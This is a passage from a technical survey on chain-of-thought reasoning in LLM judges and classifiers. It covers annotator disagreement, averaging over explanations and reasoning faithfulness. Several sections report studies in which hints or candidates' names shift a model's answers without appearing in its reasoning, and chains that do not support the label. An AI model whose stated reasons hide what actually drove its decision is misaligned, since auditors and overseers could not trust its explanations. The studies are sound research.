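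Wang and colleagues then compared judges that wrote a short chain of thought before scoring with judges that scored directly. The chain narrowed the score distribution in every setting where they reported its width. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 without a chain to 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. This is sharpening, in which the model follows one line of reasoning and loses the uncertainty it had before.

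| Judge (accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean) | Scoring, with chain | Scoring, direct | Ranking, with chain | Ranking, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

In the scoring columns, where the judge rates each answer separately, the chain lowered accuracy for all four judges, though only slightly for GPT-4o. In the ranking columns, where the judge chooses the better of two answers, the chain raised accuracy for the three smaller judges. It narrowed Llama's distribution here too, from 0.318 to 0.215, so a narrower distribution doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers is harder for small models, and that these models gain more from reasoning than they lose in information.

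Part of the gap in scores comes from using the mean, which benefits most from a wide distribution. Under the mode, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.6% with a chain and 72.2% without, a gap of 2.6 points instead of 6.6.

These accuracies are little evidence of how the methods handle disagreement, because RewardBench has one preferred answer per pair, and on MT-Bench, the study's other main data set, the group measured accuracy only where the human annotators were unanimous. But they also computed squared errors on all of MT-Bench, using the average human judgment as the target. For direct scores, switching from the mode to the mean lowered this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. Keeping the full distribution therefore also helps when the annotators disagree.

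The study used one greedy chain per judgment and lists combining many chains among the things it did not try. Its results therefore compare a single explanation with a direct answer and do not test the marginal prediction. Averaging over sampled chains would remove the variance that comes from relying on one chain, but we don't know whether it would also beat the direct scores.

### Judges that benefit from reasoning

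*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It tests small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off, and reports that thinking raised accuracy by about ten points.

| Qwen3-4B as judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Several direct judgments combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
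| Direct, with written criteria | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as one direct judgment, while combining several direct judgments took three times as much and helped very little. Safety was the only area where a written list of criteria worked better than thinking. The thinking judge was also more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, it gave the same verdict 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the direct judge.

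These results are easier to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues than the two titles suggest. The Qwen3 judges chose between two answers, the setting where reasoning also helped small judges in Wang and colleagues' study. They had also been trained to reason at length, while the earlier judges were only told to explain briefly. Finally, Jayarao and colleagues counted final verdicts, so their direct judges did not benefit from averaging over the full distribution.

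A judge can also read the reasoning of the model whose answer it is judging. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares judgments made with and without this reasoning. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 75.8% of these answers correctly without the reasoning and 84.0% with it, because it noticed more of the mistakes. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 58.2% to 33.2%, and it accepted 88% of the answers. Strong judges did not always benefit, and on a set of harder questions Claude's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4%. The judge observes this reasoning, so it can legitimately condition on it, but a weak judge treats it as better evidence than it is.

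Both studies score judges against one correct verdict. By that standard, a judge improves when the probability it gives the better answer rises from 0.60 to 0.95, even if 40% of people prefer the other answer.

### Reasoning models and annotator disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well language models predict human disagreement. They compared ordinary chat models answering directly, the same models with a chain of thought, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which they class as RLVR models. They tested each approach at five model sizes, with and without examples in the prompt, and with two ways of expressing a distribution, for a total of 60 settings. The tasks were to predict labels for hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers.

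For each task, the group selected 200 items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority. On these items, the RLVR models came closer to the human split than the ordinary models did in only 18% of comparisons. Chain of thought helped the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the RLVR models did not do clearly better or worse overall. Making them think longer rarely helped.

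The next table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who chose the positive label, for divided items and prompts without examples.

| Task | Ordinary model, direct | Ordinary model, chain of thought | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
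| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Without examples in the prompt, the RLVR models did worse than ordinary chain of thought on all five tasks but better than direct answers on four. With examples, they also did worse than direct answers on four of the five. So the 18% doesn't mean that long reasoning is always worse than none.

All the averages in this table are poor in absolute terms. The true share on a divided item lies between one third and two thirds, so always answering 50% would be off by at most 0.167. The models' main error was that they predicted too much agreement. ModernBERT, a small network that the group trained on thousands of items with several human labels each, had an average distance between 0.094 and 0.153 on every task except hate speech, where it was 0.246.

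Ni and colleagues compared the texts that DeepSeek-R1, an RLVR model, and V3, an ordinary model, produced for a sample of 40 items on which their predictions differed. In 85% of cases, R1's text focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's text took account of people with different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one correct answer causes this difference. This explanation would fit the loss of diversity under RLVR, although RLVR models and ordinary models also differ in other parts of their training.

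### Stating a distribution or sampling one

Ni and colleagues obtained each model's distribution in two ways. For a stated distribution, they asked the model what proportion of annotators would choose the positive label. For a sampled distribution, they asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. Across 120 comparisons, the stated distribution was closer to the human one in 92.5% of cases on random items and 98.3% on divided items. In 95% of cases, it was also better at predicting which items would divide people. But it was better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3%.

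This result is one of the clearest on human disagreement, but it is weaker evidence against averaging over explanations than it first appears. Noise explains part of the mismatch between the model's sampled answers and the human labels. Even if a model's answers followed a 50–50 split perfectly, the share in a sample of ten would be off by 0.12 on average. The wording of the question probably matters more. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of people would call the kettle message a complaint. If asked for the most likely human label, it should answer "complaint" every time, so its sampled distribution would be 100% to 0% instead of 60% to 40%.

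The comparison therefore changes both the question and the way of combining answers. It shows that counting majority labels is a bad way to estimate disagreement, but it is not evidence against averaging several stated distributions, as some forecasting systems do with stated probabilities.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two tasks, predicting the distribution of labels for an item and predicting the label each annotator would give it. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that averaging predictions and majority voting both improved their results consistently, but Best-of-N, which generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, did not. Best-of-N works well in mathematics, where one solution can be right and the others wrong. When several readings are legitimate, selecting one brings back the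 assumption of a single explanation.

### One model's spread and a population's spread

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found that sampling many chains from one model gives very different results from asking many people. The study used 210 short inferences, such as whether a girl's father read her a story, given that she looked pale. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each inference 30 times.

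The models' ratings almost never varied as much as the human ones, and Gemini 3's varied less on every item. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, and matched people best on inferences that nearly everyone found very likely or very unlikely. A new group of 30 people produced similar distributions on a sample of the items, so the human spread wasn't just carelessness.

In 90 of the 100 chains that Kamath and colleagues read, the model explicitly considered other things that might have happened, so the narrow spread did not come from ignoring alternatives. The model considered them within each chain, and the chains then ended in similar numbers. If a model listed all three readings of the kettle message every time and always concluded "60%", there would be no spread, yet its stated probability would match the human split. The spread across chains measures how much the conclusion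 depends on chance in the sampling, not how much people disagree.

Even when each chain follows a single reading, the weights can be wrong. To reproduce the human label distribution, the model would have to write each explanation with probability equal to the share of people who have it in mind, and there is no reason to expect this from ordinary training. If a model writes the three kettle explanations 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, but 50%, 30% and 20% of people hold them, its marginal prediction is 0.77 instead of 0.60.

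People also bring different experiences and values to a text, whereas every chain from a model comes from the same parameters. Kamath and colleagues tried to increase the variation by asking models to answer as different personas, but this had little effect. Raising the temperature didn't produce human-like variation either, and at high temperatures the models often wrote endless random text before reaching that level of variation. Pooling the answers of all the models brought the distributions closer to the human ones, but a second group of people still matched the first group much more closely than the pooled models did.

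## What remains of the explanation when predictions are averaged

A classifier that averages over the three readings of "You will not forget this film" gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 and returns "no". The reading as praise gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and the other two each give it 0.20, so no single reading gives 0.48. If the reviewer asks why the classifier returned "no", it has no single explanation to show, though people affected by a decision, auditors and judges usually want one reason.

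### The case for showing one explanation

A reviewer can read and dispute a single explanation because it is short and definite. For example, if the explanation is that the line was a joke, the reviewer can reply that it wasn't.

An explanation's length also affects how well people can use it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 25 people rate each of several kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. Full chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 for how well people understood them and 4.65 for mental demand, while summaries of the same chains scored 4.55 and 2.87. But training on the full chains gave the most accurate results for three of four smaller models, so the text that helps a model most may be the hardest for people to use. If one such chain is tiring to read, forty of them would not explain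 a prediction to most readers.

The objection to showing a chosen explanation is that it misrepresents how the label arose. Suppose the system explains its "no" by saying that the film was too disturbing. This leaves out the contribution of the joke reading and the fact that "yes" was almost as probable. The system also chose this explanation to fit a label it had already settled on, like the explanations ELV displayed.

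*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent), utility (whether it helps them reach their goal) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction). Sun warns that explanations that are plausible but not faithful may give users unjustified confidence.

A simple compromise is to show a random sampled chain that ends in the winning label. For the film review, that chain would give the disturbing reading 54% of the time, the joke 38% and praise 8%. Two people who submit the same line and get the same "no" would have a 56% chance of getting different reasons.

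### The posterior as an explanation

Those percentages are the posterior over explanations, and the system could report them directly.

| Explanation | Before the label | Given "yes" | Given "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Too disturbing | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| A joke about a bad film | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Each posterior probability is the share of the label's total probability that comes from one explanation, such as 0.28/0.52 = 0.54, so the shares in a column together account for the whole prediction. Rejection sampling can estimate these shares. Out of 40 chains, about 21 would end in "no", which would give the estimate of 0.54 a standard error of about 0.11.

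It helps to show the prior next to the posterior. The disturbing reading and the joke reading both give "no" a probability of 0.80, so both shares are 1.54 times their prior values. The disturbing reading has a larger share of "no" because its prior was higher, not because it is a stronger reason.

The full list of explanations also shows what would change the decision. If the reviewer proves that the line was not a joke, the other two explanations keep their relative weights and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.57. If the reviewer instead proves that the film wasn't disturbing, it rises to 0.63. Either correction changes the label from "no" to "yes". A reviewer who saw only the explanation that the film was disturbing would not know that refuting the joke could matter.

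The 0.54 posterior describes where the model's "no" came from, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the film disturbed the reviewer. That chance is still 0.35 until someone learns whether the reviewer actually recommends the film, because the model's own label is not evidence about the reviewer. The posterior also doesn't explain why the model gave praise a prior probability of 0.40.

### Deciding which texts give the same explanation

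The table has three rows because the example has only three explanations. A thousand chains of thought about the same review would probably all be different texts, each with a tiny share of the posterior. Theoretical work can avoid this problem by assumption. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, treats each chain as a choice from a finite library of strategies. With real texts, someone has to decide which ones give the same explanation, and this decision changes the report. If the joke and the disturbing reading count as one explanation, it accounts for 92% of "no".

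Automatic clustering requires no such decision in advance, but its groups may mean little to a reader. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered sentences from the reasoning of the open model gpt-oss-20b by the model's internal activations. One method labeled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. Another assigned every sentence to one of 12 clusters, but the clusters barely matched separate labels of each sentence's function, with an agreement of 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Global CoT Analysis* merges near-identical steps, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3", across many chains for one prompt, and calls the resulting graph "detailed but messy".

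Similar texts can also lead to opposite answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training, and found 71 cases in which a model's answer agreed with the document under one prompt and contradicted it under another. The two reasoning chains in each case had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for chains with the same answer and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about a Japanese astronomer both times, but accepted the false claim that he was a politician only once. The prompts in each pair differed, so the chains are not samples from a single p(z|x), but they show that a clustering method could easily group texts with opposite conclusions.

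A language model can do the grouping instead. In *FlowBalance* (2026), a judge model summarizes the strategy of each solution to a mathematics problem and then groups the summaries. Its instructions count solutions that differ only in wording, notation or length as the same strategy, but coordinate and synthetic geometry as different strategies. Orney and colleagues tell their judge to ignore the final answer and to put junk output in a separate group. Ignoring the answer is essential for a posterior over explanations, because a judge that used the label could split every reading into a "yes" version and a "no" version, and the posterior would then partly repeat the label.

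Such rules are harder to write for people's motives than for mathematics. It isn't obvious whether "the violence upset the viewer" is the same explanation as "too disturbing". Kamath and colleagues also found that most of the chains they read weighed several scenarios, so some chains don't belong to any single group.

### Resampling from each sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure the effects of individual sentences instead of sorting whole chains. They argue that a single chain is inadequate for causal claims, because it is one draw from a distribution over many possible chains. If a chain contains "the reviewer sounds sarcastic" and ends in "no", the model might have answered "no" just as often without that sentence. Their basic method has four steps:

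1. Cut the chain just before a sentence.
2. Let the model continue from there many times, usually 100, and record the final answers.
3. Keep the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare their answers with those from runs that keep the original sentence.

The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two answer distributions. Each distribution is a marginal prediction that starts partway through a chain, since it averages over everything the model might still write.

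A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, which can make an important idea look irrelevant. Macar and colleagues therefore look for the closest match to the deleted sentence in the new text, resample again from that point, and continue until nothing similar appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They measure the idea's effect using only the runs in which it no longer appears. In a case study of AI agents, the models' stated motives had little causal effect on their decisions.

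In another study, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which its answers varied, each with four names that suggested a Black or White woman or man. For each résumé and name they sampled 500 chains, or 16,000 in total, and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated the average change in the rate of "yes" after each group. These are some of the larger effects, each from a single résumé.

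| Typical sentence | Change in "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +7.5 |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets." | +3.6 |
| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 |

Few people reading a chain would have picked out the first and last of these sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that the first serves as a reminder that an interview requires less than a job offer. By contrast, "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a "no" 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

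The effects are not always consistent. The paper describes remarks about overqualification as strong reasons for "no", but in its detailed results, "So maybe he's overqualified" raises the rate of "yes" by about one point on four of the eight résumés. Small effects like this are probably uncertain, because each sentence had only one new continuation.

### Influences that no text mentions

Chains about résumés almost never mention ethnicity or gender, but the names still had an effect. Sentences that made an interview more likely appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on average, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This reason doesn't appear in any single chain because it is only a difference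 in frequency between thousands of chains. An auditor would have to change the name and compare the two distributions to find it, since sampling more chains for one candidate wouldn't reveal it.

Macar and colleagues used hints to study this kind of influence more closely. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a remark that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They moved its first few sentences to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times.

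The more sentences Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had shifted many steps slightly, including decisions about whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" and see it as a real but biased line of thought, not a justification invented for an answer the model already had. The chains share this bias, so averaging can't remove it, and a posterior over explanations would include the arguments the hint encouraged but not the hint itself.

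Drawing more samples sometimes reveals a hidden influence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) sampled 128 chains per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. The chance that at least one of 16 such chains mentioned the professor in the hint was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in the formatting of the prompt instead, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention for these models. The figures are rough because the model used to detect mentions of the hint made many mistakes.

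Even a 90% chance that at least one chain mentions the hint would not make it prominent in an averaged explanation. If one chain in eight mentions the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 1 − (7/8)^16, or 88%. But the hint's posterior share would be about 0.13, even if it had influenced every chain.

### When the label does not follow from the explanation

The sum over explanations is valid whether or not the model relies on its reasoning, because p(y|x,z) allows the label to depend on the input directly. Reading the posterior as a list of reasons requires a stronger assumption, that the label depends on x only through the explanation:

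p(y|x,z) = p(y|z)

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) calls this structure a causal chain and contrasts it with a common cause, in which the prompt produces both the chain of thought and the answer, but the chain of thought does not affect the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes a mixture of the two as most likely in practice.

If the explanation and the label were related only through a common cause, the label probabilities would be the same after every explanation, and the posterior would equal the prior. If the probabilities differ, the difference must come from the text of the explanations, because the input is the same each time. But it may come from a conclusion stated at the end rather than the reasoning before it. The guides that pasted in the correct answer during training are an extreme example of this.

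*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested how closely GPT-4's answers follow its chains of thought. GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded one letter per step in its chain, so the answer should have been those letters in order. Each row below covers 100 words.

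| Shift and type of word | Correct answers | Correct answers after a wrong chain | Wrong answers after a correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 places, common word | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 4 places, common word | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 13 places, nonsense word | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 places, nonsense word | 8 | 1 | 14 |

For common words, most of the correct answers followed a chain with at least one wrong letter. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the model may still answer "stay" because it is a much more probable word than "staz". For nonsense words, the same tendency leads to wrong answers after correct chains. A shift of 13 is common on the internet, so Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have two ways to reach the answer, through the chain or directly from memory.

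GPT-4's accuracy still depended on the chain. When GPT-4 was prompted to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about the level of answering without a chain, which was zero for most shifts. GPT-4 therefore seems to have used its chain as a set of clues rather than as a derivation.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial grade-school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid chains for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid chain, but at 23 operations, 31.6% did. More than half of these invalid chains had correct syntax and arithmetic but didn't fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. The answer can still be correct if the wrong quantity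 happens to have the same value as the right one.

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words and symbols in the first tenth of the sentences in each training chain. The models learned to write scrambled openings, and none of their chains passed the check. But they still solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, compared with 83.3% after training on clean chains and 18.0% after training without chains. The scrambled text was useful to the model even though no reader could have followed it. With three tenths of the sentences scrambled, accuracy fell to 43.5%. The experiment used tiny models on one artificial task, and an invalid chain doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

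### Measuring how much the text matters

Zaman and Srivastava estimate how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, c the chain the model writes without the hint, and c_h the chain it writes with the hint:

direct effect = p(question with hint, c) − p(question, c)

effect through the chain = p(question, c_h) − p(question, c)

The professor's hint had an effect through the chain of thought that was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three data sets, even when the chain didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was often about as large. With other hints, the direct effect was mostly larger when hidden data in the prompt revealed the answer, but the effect through the chain was mostly larger when black squares marked it. So a model may rely on its written reasoning for one input and largely bypass it for another.

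In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replace the model's internal activations at the positions of the chain of thought with activations from a run without one. They then check whether this lowers the probability of the answer more than the same change at random positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger Phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. A low score may mean that the model did not use the chain, but it may also mean that the model used the chain in an early layer and stored the result elsewhere.

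Deleting or garbling the chain of reasoning and counting how many answers change overstates how much a model depends on its reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning changes a model's behavior by itself.

Averaging can therefore improve accuracy without producing reasons for the label. If the answer depends partly on the input and partly on clues in a faulty chain of reasoning, a vote over many chains can still cancel random errors. But the posterior would then assign precise weights to texts that don't support the label.

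A designer can enforce the assumption by hiding the input from the part of the system that predicts the label, as Lei and colleagues nearly did. Each posterior share then describes a real route from the input to the label, although this restriction reduced accuracy somewhat on e-SNLI. Even this design guarantees only that the label came from the text. The scrambled chains show that a text can contain information a model can use but a person can't read.
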